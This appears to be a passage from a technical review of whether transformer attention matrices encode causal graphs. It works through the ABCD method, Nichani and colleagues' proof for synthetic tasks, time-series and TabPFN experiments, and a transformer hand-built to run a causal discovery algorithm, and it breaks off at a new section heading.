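The derivation starts from a linear SCM, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a noise term. A chain of three variables with weights of 0.5 looks like this:

- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = 0.5 X₁ + U₂
- X₃ = 0.5 X₂ + U₃

Let G be the matrix of these weights, so that entry (i, j) is the direct effect of variable j on variable i, and is zero if there is no arrow. Then X = GX + U, and solving for X gives

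X = (I − G)⁻¹U

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + G + G² + …, in which G covers single arrows, G² covers paths of two arrows, and so on. Each entry of the inverse is therefore the total effect of one variable on another along all paths. In the chain, X₁ has a total effect of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on X₃, although no arrow connects them directly.

An attention head computes Z = AV, where A is the attention matrix, V has one row of values per token, and Z is the output. This has the same form as the equation for X. Rohekar and colleagues treat each column of V as one draw of the noise terms, and the matching column of Z as one observation of the variables. The covariance matrix of the outputs is then A C Aᵀ, where C is the covariance matrix of the values. They assume C is the identity matrix, meaning that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The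 output covariance then simplifies to AAᵀ. If the noise terms of the SCM are also independent with variance 1, the covariance matrix of X is (I − G)⁻¹ times its transpose. Setting the two covariance matrices equal lets A stand for (I − G)⁻¹. Under this interpretation, an attention weight measures a total effect, so even a large weight need not correspond to an arrow.

In a GPT-style model the causal mask makes A triangular, just as (I − G)⁻¹ is triangular when causes come before their effects. But (I − G)⁻¹ has ones on its diagonal, while the rows of A sum to 1. The GPT version of the method therefore divides each row by its diagonal entry. For one suitable attention matrix, the result is exactly the total-effect matrix of the chain:

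| Token | Attention row | Row divided by its diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |

### Deleting edges with independence tests

For this matrix we could invert the last column of the table and read off G. Rohekar and colleagues instead use constraint-based causal discovery, a family of algorithms that can allow for hidden confounders. These algorithms rely on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one gives no further information about the other. *CausalRec* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which applies the attention method to online shopping, uses the example of customers who buy both a phone case and a cable. The purchases are correlated because people buy both for a new phone. Among customers who have just bought a phone,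 the correlation should disappear.

For linear relations with normally distributed noise, the test statistic is the partial correlation. With ρ₁₂ for the correlation between variables 1 and 2, the partial correlation of 1 and 3 given 2 is

(ρ₁₃ − ρ₁₂ρ₂₃) / √((1 − ρ₁₂²)(1 − ρ₂₃²))

In the three-token example, ρ₁₂ is 0.447, ρ₂₃ is 0.488 and ρ₁₃ is 0.218. The product of the first two is also 0.218, so the partial correlation between tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is zero. The algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of tokens and deletes an edge when it finds a set of other tokens that makes the pair independent. Here it deletes the edge between tokens 1 and 3.

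These tests also determine the direction of some arrows. Suppose a sprinkler runs on a timer, so whether it runs is independent of rain. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler did not run, it must have rained. Rain and the sprinkler therefore become dependent once we know whether the grass is wet, and this pattern shows that neither is an effect of wet grass.

Drawing causal conclusions from such tests requires two assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its effects. The faithfulness assumption is that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from a coincidence, such as two effects cancelling out.

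Even then, several causal graphs often fit the test results. The chain from 1 to 2 to 3, the reverse chain, and a graph in which 2 causes both 1 and 3 all imply the same independences. The output is therefore a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the graphs that fit, including those with hidden confounders. An arrowhead at a token means that it does not cause the token at the other end of the edge, a tail means that it does, perhaps indirectly, and a circle means that the tests do not determine which. If we also assume that later tokens cannot cause earlier ones, the example gives 1 o→ 2 → 3. Token 2 causes token 3, but either token 1 causes token 2 or something hidden causes both.

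Rohekar and colleagues call the procedure Attention-Based Causal Discovery, or ABCD. The 2023 version was for BERT, which has no causal mask, so its tokens attend in both directions. The GPT version saves time by using the order of the tokens. It sets the last token aside, learns the graph of the others in the same way, then reconnects the last token to all of them and tests only the new edges.

Dividing each row by its diagonal entry doesn't affect these tests, because it only changes the units of each token's output and correlations don't depend on units. The raw attention rows in the table give the same values of 0.447, 0.488 and 0.218. The rescaling changes how we interpret the numbers, but not which edges remain after the tests.

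The tests also require a cutoff for "close enough to zero". ABCD converts each partial correlation into a p-value and, in the GPT experiments, deletes the edge if the p-value is at least 0.01. The conversion depends on the number of observations. Suppose the third attention row were (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which makes the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 about 0.15. With 100 observations the p-value is also about 0.15 and ABCD deletes the edge, but with 1,000 it is about three in a million and ABCD keeps the edge. An attention matrix, however, is a single table that the model computes from its input, not a sample. The number of columns in V would be a natural choice, since the derivation counts each column as an observation, but ABCD calculates its correlations from A without using those columns. So the p-values do not really measure sampling error, and the graph depends partly on a number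 of observations that cannot be determined from the attention matrix.

### Explaining film reviews

The 2023 paper tests the graphs indirectly, by using them to explain a model's predictions. The CLEANN algorithm (Causal Explanations from Attention in Neural Networks) searches for the smallest set of words responsible for a prediction. It learns a graph with ABCD and finds the words that the graph links to the prediction. It then removes each word separately and reruns the model. If no single removal changes the prediction, CLEANN tries linked sets of two words, then three, and stops at the first set whose removal changes it.

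Rohekar and colleagues applied this to a BERT model that classifies film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. One of the two comparison methods, Pure-Attention, builds its set directly from the attention weights. The other, Smart-Attention, adds a word only if removing it narrows the gap between the original prediction and the runner-up. The average number of words in the explanation, over 25,000 reviews of each length, was:

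| Tokens in review | Pure-Attention | Smart-Attention | CLEANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.52 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 8.88 | 4.63 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 12.71 | 6.03 | 3.58 |
| 60 | 13.14 | 6.41 | 3.53 |

For one negative review, CLEANN selected "bad" and "but", while the other methods selected "bad" and an irrelevant word, either "pizza" or "cinema". In a second experiment, on a film recommender, CLEANN's sets were smaller than Pure-Attention's in about a quarter of sessions and larger in about a tenth.

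These are good results for an explanation tool, especially because CLEANN checks each candidate set by rerunning the model, but they are weaker evidence for the graphs. A program that tried every word, then every pair, then every triple would find the smallest set without a graph, and a 20-token review has only 1,140 triples. CLEANN also searches in order of size, which may explain part of its advantage over methods that build up a set word by word. Running the same search on a graph with randomly rearranged edges would show how much the graph contributes.

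An edge between "bad" and the classification also concerns only what influenced the model's output, not the causes of events. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, call this within-model causality and distinguish it from behind-data causality, which concerns the processes that produced the data. They cite the 2023 paper as an example of mixing the two. They slightly misdescribe that paper as assuming each token depends only on the token a fixed distance back, when ABCD assumes nothing so specific. But their distinction applies to the derivation, which begins with the covariances of a head's outputs and ends with the graph that generated the sequence.

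In their 2023 paper, Rohekar and colleagues use a theorem to connect the graph over a model's final outputs to the graph over its input tokens. The theorem assumes that the outputs represent each input token uniquely, which BERT's training encourages by making the model predict tokens from the outputs at their positions. They infer that the two graphs must match. This doesn't follow, because a head in which every token attends almost entirely to itself can represent each token uniquely, yet its graph would have no arrows, whatever process had generated the text.

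### Othello and chess

Games are a better test case, because their rules determine which moves depend on which. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so each move affects which later moves are legal. Rohekar and colleagues used one GPT model that other researchers had trained on about 132,000 real Othello games, and another trained on about 2.9 million chess games. Both were trained only on sequences of moves, without the board or the rules. The test sequences were random legal moves, which are quite different from those of people trying to win. After 15 such moves in Othello, the model's next move was legal 88 percent of the time.

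One Othello example shows the method at its best. Black's first move flips a disc that makes Black's second move possible, while White's reply in between does not depend on Black's first move. The recovered graph has an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second, but none from Black's first move to White's reply. White's second move depends on both players' first moves, and the graph has an arrow to it from each.

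For the larger experiments, the researchers did not count how many arrows match the rules. They calculated a confidence score from the p-values of all the tests that ABCD runs on a matrix:

R = H(independent) − H(dependent)

H is entropy, which is higher when the p-values are more spread out. The first term covers p-values of at least 0.01, and the second covers the rest. A matrix with a definite structure should have a high R, because p-values spread out evenly when two variables are independent and cluster near zero when they are clearly dependent.

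In both games, the model's moves were more often legal when R was high. To see which tests R needs, the researchers compared its average before legal and illegal moves for sequences of different lengths. When they used only the plain correlations between pairs of tokens, which they describe as relying on raw attention values, the difference was significant only at length 20. With only the tests that condition on exactly one other token, it was significant only at length 17, and with both kinds together, at 17 and 20. With the full set of tests, it was significant at lengths 15 to 22, and average R was higher before legal moves at every length tested.

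This suggests that the conditional tests capture information that the pairwise correlations do not. The evidence would be more convincing with a direct comparison of the two scores, since one can be significant and the other not even when they differ very little. The results for neighbouring lengths are also not independent, because the same 1,000 Othello sequences were used at every length, cut short at different points.

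They also removed attention heads from the last layer, which has eight. The model made more legal moves when they removed the heads with the lowest R first than when they removed those with the highest R first. This intervention on the model shows that R is related to how useful a head is.

It is less clear what R measures. A high score does not mean that the graph is correct, because the formula does not use the rules of the game. Attention may be more sharply focused in positions that resemble the training games, where the model also plays better. That could produce both the correlation with legal moves and the pruning result. Pruning heads in order of how focused their attention is would test this. R can also fall when a head encodes the structure perfectly. P-values spread out under independence because of sampling error, but there is no sampling here, so a head that encoded the three-token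 chain perfectly would have a partial correlation of exactly zero and a p-value of exactly 1. In a longer sequence with many such independences, all of those p-values would be 1, which gives the lowest possible entropy and reduces R.

Rohekar and colleagues tell general readers that the models could internalise the mechanics of the games and were not just imitating the sequences they had seen. More direct support for that conclusion comes from probes that read the board from the hidden states of an Othello model. The rules determine which earlier moves made each move possible, so researchers could also work out the correct graph for every test game and count how many of its arrows ABCD recovers.

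### Every masked attention matrix gives a graph

The algebra cannot fail for a GPT-style model, whatever the model has learned. Softmax, the function that turns a head's comparisons into weights, always gives a positive weight to every position the mask allows, so the diagonal of A is positive and we can always divide by it. The result, call it M, is triangular with ones on the diagonal. Every such matrix has an inverse of the same form. We can therefore set

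G = I − M⁻¹

and G has entries only below the diagonal, which means arrows only from earlier tokens to later ones and no cycles. This works for an untrained model, and for a string of random tokens.

A head that ignores its input and attends equally to every position the mask allows still yields a tidy causal graph. For three tokens, its rows are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the formula then gives a chain in which token 1 causes token 2 and token 2 causes token 3, both with weight 1. The partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is zero, so the independence test also deletes the edge between them. More tokens give a longer chain, and the graph is the same for any text of the same length.

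Not every causal graph can be translated into an attention matrix. Because attention weights are positive, all the total effects in M are positive, and so are all the correlations that ABCD calculates. In the lawn example from the first section, rain and the sprinkler are negatively correlated because the gardener never waters in the rain. No single attention matrix can represent that correlation under this scheme. An attention matrix also cannot represent two tokens as exactly independent, though a very small weight comes close.

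An attention matrix can always be written as a structural causal model (SCM), so writing it as one is no evidence that the transformer has learned about causes. Evidence would have to come from a match between the SCM's graph and something outside the transformer, such as the rules of Othello.

Rohekar and colleagues accept part of this, writing that the attention layer captures correlations between tokens and so supports only "rung-1 inference", the lowest of Pearl's three levels. They argue that the underlying causal structure induces these correlations, and that causal discovery can recover many of the causes from them under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions. They also suggest that training may be more likely to find a causal model than a model of surface statistics if both predict the next token well enough, because the causal model may be more compact. They present this only as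 a possibility, and it needs testing because a head can yield a graph unrelated to what generated the text, as the uniform head does.

The 2023 paper also responds to the argument that attention is not explanation. According to the paper, earlier attempts to explain predictions with attention assumed that tokens with large weights influence the output, and so ignored conditional independence. This is a fair criticism of simple heatmaps. Conditional independence tests use more of the matrix and can reject an edge despite a large weight, but they can't correct for weights that don't reflect the right correlations.

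### How realistic are the assumptions?

The most doubtful assumption is that the covariance matrix of the values is the identity. Rohekar and colleagues justify it with the central limit theorem and the independence of the columns in the weight matrix that computes the values. The central limit theorem implies that sums of many independent terms are roughly normally distributed, but it doesn't imply that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated. The assumption requires the value vectors of all tokens to have about the same length and to point in unrelated directions. If the same word occurs twice, its two value vectors will probably be similar, which would violate the assumption.

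In the three-token chain, if the values of tokens 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5, the partial correlation of the actual outputs is about 0.46, not zero. ABCD would still delete the edge because it uses only the attention weights. Value vectors of unequal length also change the correlations. If token 1 is an attention sink whose value vector is a tenth as long as the others, the correlation between the outputs of tokens 1 and 2 falls from 0.45 to 0.05.

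Han, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *C2DLM*, acknowledge the covariance argument but say that attention sinks distort attention maps and make them harder to interpret. They use value-weighted attention, which corrects for the length of value vectors but not for correlations between them. They also have a different aim, which is to train a language model's attention to match a causal graph taken from a stronger model. This would be largely unnecessary if ordinary training already produced that match.

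Hou and colleagues try to strengthen the derivation with a known result about linear SCMs. If all the noise terms have the same variance, the data determine a single graph rather than a set of possible ones. In the chain, for instance, X₁ has variance 1 and X₂ has variance 1.25, so X₂ must be the effect. They argue that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's hidden state to a standard size, ensures equal noise variances. But the head multiplies the rescaled states by another weight matrix to get the values, which can make the variances unequal again. If a later normalisation gave X₁ and X₂ themselves equal variances, it would remove the difference needed to identify the direction.

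ABCD also uses only the last attention layer, on the grounds that tokens cannot influence one another after it and that earlier layers only supply context, which the derivation treats as noise terms. But an early head might already have copied information about "rain" to the position of "slippery". The last layer would then not have to connect the two words, and their causal relation would be missing from the graph. The equation Z = AV also leaves out the previous hidden state, to which the layer adds its output.

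Each head in the last layer gives a separate graph, so the Othello model's eight heads give eight graphs for one game. The researchers interpret them as a mixture of eight SCMs. If one head's graph has an arrow from move 3 to move 7 and another's does not, we can't tell from the graphs which one describes the game. Each graph is also specific to one sequence. This is reasonable for a game or a story, but it rules out the usual check of whether new data from the same process give the same graph. Rohekar and colleagues do say that the arrows among earlier tokens should stay the same when the sequence gets longer. In a GPT-style model, the causal mask guarantees this because later tokens cannot change the attention rows of earlier ones, so checking for it would not test the interpretation.

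Hidden confounders are another problem, although the method is meant to allow for them. The GPT version accounts for a hidden variable by deleting its row and column from the total-effect matrix. Suppose a hidden variable H causes both X₁ and X₂, each with weight 1 and its own noise, and neither X₁ nor X₂ affects the other. Their correlation is 0.5. Deleting H leaves the identity matrix, meaning each token attends only to itself, so ABCD would treat the two as independent. To reproduce the correlation of 0.5, token 2 would have to give 37 percent of its attention to token 1. That weight would not measure a total effect, because token 1 has no effect on token 2. So when there are hidden confounders, an attention matrix that matches the correlations can't also match the total effects.

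Faithfulness is less of a problem in theory, because two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. In practice, the problem is usually that partial correlations that should be zero come out slightly nonzero, because a trained model only approximates the process behind its data. Hugo Math (2026), in *seq2cause*, calls exact zeros unrealistic for imperfect models and requires true causal links to exceed a threshold that depends on the model's prediction error.

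Math's method also avoids most of the problems with attention matrices by running the independence tests on the model's output probabilities. It measures how much an earlier event changes the predicted probability of a later one, given the events before it. To separate direct effects from indirect ones, it replaces the events in between with random ones. On synthetic sequences, more than 80 percent of the links it found were correct, even when noise had replaced 40 percent of the earlier events. Because the tests use the model's predictions, a head with uniform attention could not produce a tidy graph by itself. But the method assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that causes come before their effects in the sequence, and it measures the model's predictions, not how the model represents causes internally.

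The assumption about order suits vehicle fault logs, which Math studied, and games, where a later move cannot affect an earlier one, but it does not suit ordinary text. In "The grass was wet because it had rained", the GPT version of ABCD can only draw an arrow from "wet" to "rained" or attribute the link to a hidden confounder. Han and colleagues found a similar problem in training when they fine-tuned models on written reasoning whose steps were either in causal order or shuffled, so that results could come before their causes. With shuffled steps, the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a GPT-style model, fell from 61 to 19 percent, while a model without a causal mask stayed at about 38 percent. A much smaller GPT-style model did not get worse, so the mask probably does not fully explain the drop.

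Comparisons of attention with known causal graphs give mixed results. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) report that attention scores reveal much of the structure in one-layer transformers but little in deep ones. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) reports that attention weights in a 12-layer model for tables distinguish direct causes from other variables only modestly better than chance.

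## When the true causal graph is known, does a transformer's attention recover it?

The correct causal graph for ordinary text is unknown, so there is nothing to compare an attention matrix with. Researchers can instead choose a graph, generate data from it and train a transformer on the data. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that in one such setting the attention weights converge to the graph. Later work on time series and tables tests deeper models.

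### A fixed graph over positions

In Nichani and colleagues' task, every sequence has the same number of tokens, each a letter from a small alphabet. The causal graph connects positions in the sequence and stays the same throughout training. Most positions have one parent (a direct cause), which always comes earlier, and the rest have none. The transition rule gives the probability of each letter given the parent's letter, but it changes from one sequence to the next. The last token is a random letter, and the model has to predict which letter a child of that token would be.

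Their example has five positions before the last one. Position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the only letters are A and B and that there are two equally common rules. Under one, a token copies its parent's letter 90 percent of the time. Under the other, it takes the opposite letter 90 percent of the time. The model might receive this sequence:

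| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | A | B | B | A | A | B |
| Parent | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none |

Every token that has a parent differs from that parent, so the "opposite" rule almost certainly applies and the answer is probably A. A model that used only neighbouring tokens would miss this, because one B is followed by a B and another by an A.

Two layers of attention are enough to solve the task. In the first, each token attends to its parent and copies the parent's letter into its own hidden state. In the second, the last token attends equally to all the tokens whose parent had the same letter as itself, and averages their letters. Here the last letter is B, and the tokens with a B for a parent are at positions 4 and 5, both of them A. In general, if the last letter is s, the model estimates the probability of s′ as

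(number of arrows from an s to an s′) / (number of arrows from an s)

Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on this task for a variety of graphs, using one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks. In each case, the part of the first layer that compares positions turned into the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with large entries where one position is another's parent and small entries elsewhere.

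### Why the parent scores highest

The proof covers a simplified version of this model. It fixes most weights at the pattern the experiments produced and trains only two matrices, first the one that compares positions and then the one that compares letters. At the start, each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Training then follows the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. Nichani and colleagues calculate this gradient and find that it depends on how much information each earlier token gives about the later one.

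Their measure is the χ² mutual information. For two tokens X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y)² / (P(x) P(y)) − 1

where the sum covers every pair of letters. It is zero when the tokens are independent. In the example, under the copying rule, a parent and child are AA or BB with probability 0.45 each and AB or BA with probability 0.05 each. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.01 − 1 = 0.64, and the "opposite" rule gives the same value. Each further arrow between two tokens multiplies it by 0.64 again:

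| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position 3** | **0.64** | 0.41 | | |
| **Position 4** | 0.41 | **0.64** | 0.26 | |
| **Position 5** | 0.41 | 0.26 | **0.64** | 0.17 |

The parent has the highest value in every row because of the data processing inequality. If W is related to Z only through Y, then W cannot carry more information about Z than Y does. In a graph with at most one parent per token, every other earlier token is related to token i only through i's parent.

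The gradient signal for the parent equals the mutual information. For any other token, it is at most the average of that token's mutual information and the parent's, so it stays below the parent's. The weight on the parent therefore grows fastest, until it takes nearly all the attention. By the theorem, the attention left for the other tokens shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. A token with no parent gets no information from earlier tokens, so it continues to attend to all of them equally.

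The guarantee requires long sequences and graphs that don't branch too much. If position 1 were the parent of all the others, each sequence would contain transitions from only one letter, and the model couldn't estimate the rest of the transition rule. Where the theorem applies, the trained model also predicts well under rules very different from those in training, provided that no transition is too rare. It has stored the graph in its weights and estimates the rule separately for each sequence.

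In this model, attention recovers the causal graph. A large weight indicates a direct cause, and a grandparent gets almost no attention. Under Rohekar and colleagues' interpretation, in which weights measure total effects, the grandparent would get a weight too.

### Where the direction comes from

Mutual information is symmetric. In the example, position 2 has a mutual information of 0.64 with both position 1, its cause, and position 4, its effect. The model attends to the cause because the experimenters placed every parent before its children and the causal mask hides position 4 from position 2. Nichani and colleagues note that their procedure is a special case of the Chow-Liu algorithm, an established method for finding a tree of dependencies. In their case, the order of the variables is known in advance.

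Suppose the experimenters had instead generated a chain backwards, with each token determining the one before it. Under the two rules above, every sequence would have the same probability as in a forward chain. Training would therefore produce the same model, but each token would attend to its effect. The theorem explains how attention finds which positions are directly linked, but the direction of each arrow is an assumption about the data.

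### Induction heads

When every token's parent is the token before it, the graph is a chain and the model learns an induction head, a mechanism that continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. If A has appeared twice, followed once by B and once by C, and the prompt now ends in A, the model predicts B and C with equal probability. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into its hidden state. The second layer finds the tokens whose predecessor was A and averages them, as in the branching example. Earlier researchers had linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights.

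In the synthetic chain, the experimenters made the previous token the direct cause of the next one. Training can produce the same mechanism in a language model even where the previous token isn't a cause. If a surname followed "Maria" earlier in an article, it is likely to follow the next "Maria" too, though neither word causes the other in the world. Finding an induction head in a language model is therefore little evidence that the model represents causes.

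### Several parents

For tokens with k parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a model with k heads in the first layer, each of which copies one parent. The second layer then finds tokens whose parents all match the relevant letters. Transformers they trained on graphs with two or three parents per token learned this arrangement, so the graph was spread over several heads' attention matrices. They do not prove that training must produce this result, because it is difficult to show how heads with the same task come to attend to different parents.

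The mutual-information argument can also fail. Suppose both parents are random, and their child is B with probability 0.9 when they differ and A with probability 0.9 when they match. Either parent alone gives no information about the child. But another child of the same two parents, generated by the same rule, matches the first one 82 percent of the time. Mutual information would therefore rank this sibling above both parents, even though it isn't a cause.

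Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, study a related problem they call head collapse, in which several heads learn to attend to the same parent and not to the others. They replace the usual training objective with one that ties each head to its own marginal transition kernel, the rule relating a child to one parent when the other parents are averaged out. For one version of this objective, they prove that a one-layer model's attention converges to the graph's adjacency matrix.

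The proof requires different parents to have different kernels. In the example with two random parents, the kernels are identical because each parent alone leaves the child equally likely to be A or B. A more serious limitation is that language models are trained to predict the next token, and this objective does not assign a different parent to each head.

### Deeper models and gradients

In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with one or four layers to predict the next values of simulated time series. The simulations had up to 50 variables, each depending on about three earlier values of itself or other variables. The researchers varied the delays, the noise and the form of the relations.

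They read the graph from input gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when one past value changes slightly. Their theorem says that variable j at a delay of ℓ steps is a direct cause of variable i exactly when

E[(∂ log p(Xᵢ at time t | past) / ∂Xⱼ at time t − ℓ)²] > 0

where p is the true probability density of the next value given the past. Suppose X₁ yesterday affects X₂ today, and X₂ yesterday affects X₃ today. X₁ from two days ago is correlated with X₃ today, but once we know yesterday's X₂, changing X₁ makes no difference to the best prediction of X₃. The gradient for X₁ is zero, and the theorem correctly gives no direct arrow.

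This requires four main assumptions. Every effect must occur after a delay, and the model's input window must be long enough to include all the direct causes. Faithfulness must hold, so that no influence cancels out exactly. Hidden variables may affect the target, but only if they are independent of the other past values once the direct causes are known. As in Nichani and colleagues' theorem, the direction of the arrows comes from the order of events.

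Wang and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a modified gradient calculation that divides a prediction among the inputs. They averaged the size of each input's contribution over many samples and kept the k highest-scoring inputs for each variable, so the method doesn't determine how many causes a variable has. To check the scores, they shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The two measures agreed closely, which supports the gradients as a description of the model, since the shifts changed the model's input and not the simulated system.

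Attention revealed much of the graph in the one-layer models but little in the deep ones, where it also agreed less with the relevance scores. Yet on nonlinear data and long delays, relevance scores gave more accurate graphs for the deep models than for the one-layer models. The deep models had evidently learned more of the structure, although less of it was visible in their attention.

A likely reason is that earlier layers mix information between positions, which also complicates attention in language models. In a later layer, attention to X₂ may retrieve information about X₁ that an earlier layer copied there. This explanation also fits Nichani and colleagues' model, in which the graph appears in the first layer, before any mixing.

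The word "inherently" in the title overstates the case for transformers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is about the data and applies to any model that predicts well enough. In many of their simulations, a convolutional network, which has no attention, did about as well as the transformer. On a benchmark based on real data, they scored methods by the probability of ranking a true arrow above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. A simple feed-forward network scored 0.87 on the medical data, compared with 0.72 for a small transformer. The transformer did better on the traffic data, scoring 0.70 to the feed-forward network's 0.63.

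When hidden variables violated the assumption, the graphs recovered from the transformers contained false arrows, and accuracy fell as the number of hidden variables increased. Wang and colleagues also tested Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, on three linear datasets without further training. Its forecasts were good, but the graphs they recovered from it differed noticeably from the true ones. Fine-tuning the model on the same data made the graphs more accurate.

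### Attention in a model for tables

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts missing values in one column of a table from the rows where the value is known, without changing its weights. Its developers trained it only on synthetic tables. According to *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), the tables used for version 2.5 came from structural causal models. Each new table can have a different causal graph, so TabPFN can't store one graph in its weights the way Nichani and colleagues' model does.

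A supplement to *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* examines attention in TabPFN v2, which has 12 layers with six heads each. The researchers generated 300 linear and 300 nonlinear SCMs with 5 to 12 variables, and gave the model 150 complete rows from each. They then measured how well attention from the target separates its direct causes from the other columns. The score is again the probability of ranking a true case above a false one. Averaged over the layers it is a moderate 0.74 for classification and 0.77 for regression, but this hides a large change partway through the network. For the linear SCMs, with layers counted from zero:

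| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Regression | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

By the last layer, direct causes receive an average attention weight of 0.276, while indirect causes and columns that aren't causes both receive 0.076. The average weight is similar for direct causes that raise the target (0.282) and those that lower it (0.272). Attention therefore distinguishes direct causes from other columns without indicating the sign of their effects.

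Depth had the opposite effect in the time-series models. TabPFN probably needs its early layers to identify the relevant columns from the rows before the target can attend to them selectively. In the time-series experiments with a single fixed graph, the model could learn during training which inputs were relevant.

The experiment can't establish that the target attends to causes as such, because the target was always the last variable in the causal order and so had no effects among the columns. Its direct causes were therefore also the only columns a good predictor needs, since the others add nothing once those are known. When a target does have effects, they can also help predict it, as wet grass helps predict rain. Testing a target in the middle of the graph would show whether TabPFN treats causes and effects differently.

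Links between the other columns were much harder to find. Individual heads scored close to chance on average, and the best reached only about 0.65. A logistic regression trained to predict a link from all six heads' weights together scored between 0.60 and 0.68 throughout the network. Some limited information about these links is therefore spread across the heads, but extracting it requires training on examples with known graphs. Directly linked columns also tend to be strongly correlated, and the supplement includes no test of whether the correlation alone would score as well.

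The researchers tried to change the model's predictions by biasing the target's attention toward its known direct and indirect causes. They tested this on 144 synthetic SCMs after an intervention had broken some of the misleading correlations. The model's prediction score, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, rose by 0.011 to 0.029 on average, depending on how they chose the bias strength. So this attention affects what TabPFN predicts. Biasing the attention between other columns mostly had no effect or did harm. In version 2.5, biasing the target's attention no longer helped.

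*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* used patching and ablation to find the attention heads that TabPFN 2.5's predictions depend on. Removing one head had by far the largest effect on both of the paper's synthetic datasets, although the layer with the greatest effect differed between them. This shows that the head is important, but not that it represents a causal graph.

Researchers can look for causal structure in TabPFN's hidden states as well as its attention. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that a trained decoder can recover causal graphs from the hidden states of version 2, with most of the causal information in the middle layers.

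### A transformer built to run a causal discovery algorithm

All the models above learned to predict. Roy and Karmakar (2026), in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, instead set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it carries out a causal discovery algorithm. The algorithm keeps a matrix W of candidate arrow weights and repeatedly adjusts it to predict each variable from the others with as few arrows as possible. A penalty h(W) discourages cycles. With two variables, an arrow of weight a in one direction and one of weight b in the other give

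h(W) = a²b² / 2

which is zero unless both arrows are present.

The transformer has one token per variable, and the token's hidden state includes that variable's row of W. An extra token stores the current strength of the penalty. One block of layers performs one update exactly, apart from rounding. The block needs 18 layers for up to 20 variables, and repeating it reproduces the whole run of the algorithm. On synthetic data and seven standard test networks, the transformer's updates led to the same graphs as the original algorithm, whether or not those graphs were correct.

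This transformer's hidden states hold a candidate causal graph, W, throughout, but it would be hard to read from attention. To check for cycles, one head uses the squared arrow weights as its attention scores. Heads in the following layers combine these into paths of up to two arrows, then four, then eight, so a researcher who examined a later layer would see indirect connections along with direct ones.

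The construction proves that attention layers can run such an algorithm, but when Roy and Karmakar trained ordinary attention models, the models did not reliably learn the update or apply it to larger graphs. The construction also uses a simpler form of attention, without the softmax that makes a head's weights sum to 1. It is therefore not evidence that language models learn anything similar from text.

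### From fixed positions to text

In Nichani and colleagues' task, position 2 is the parent of position 4 in every sequence, so the model can store that relationship in its weights. In text, "rain" might be the third word of one paragraph and the fortieth of another. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) object to fixed causal structures in *Selective Induction Heads* because relations between words change with context. They construct a three-layer transformer that uses the sequence it is reading to select the appropriate structure, and prove that its choice approaches the maximum likelihood solution, the one that makes the observed sequence most probable. Their model doesn't need a single fixed graph, but the graph it selects still connects tokens.

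In synthetic sequences, the tokens are the variables, so the experimenters want a graph over tokens. Words in ordinary text usually describe variables instead. In "The dogs near the fence bark", the plural "dogs" is the best guide to the verb's form, so the mutual-information argument suggests that a model should learn to attend from the verb's position back to "dogs". That attention would capture a grammatical dependency, not whether dogs cause barking, and the model would need the same pattern for "The stones near the fence are grey".

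Text also violates the assumption that there are no hidden variables. A writer's topic influences nearly every word, so "umbrella" and "puddle" tend to occur together even if neither caused the other in the story. The topic is a confounder that doesn't appear as a token, and confounders of this kind led to false arrows in the time-series experiments.

TabPFN is most like a language model here, because it must handle a new graph in every input. But each column of its table is a variable, and the rows provide many observations of how the variables vary together. In a paragraph of text, a causal relation may appear only once, and a language model would first have to combine the scattered mentions of each variable in its hidden states.

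## What can a probe on hidden states establish?

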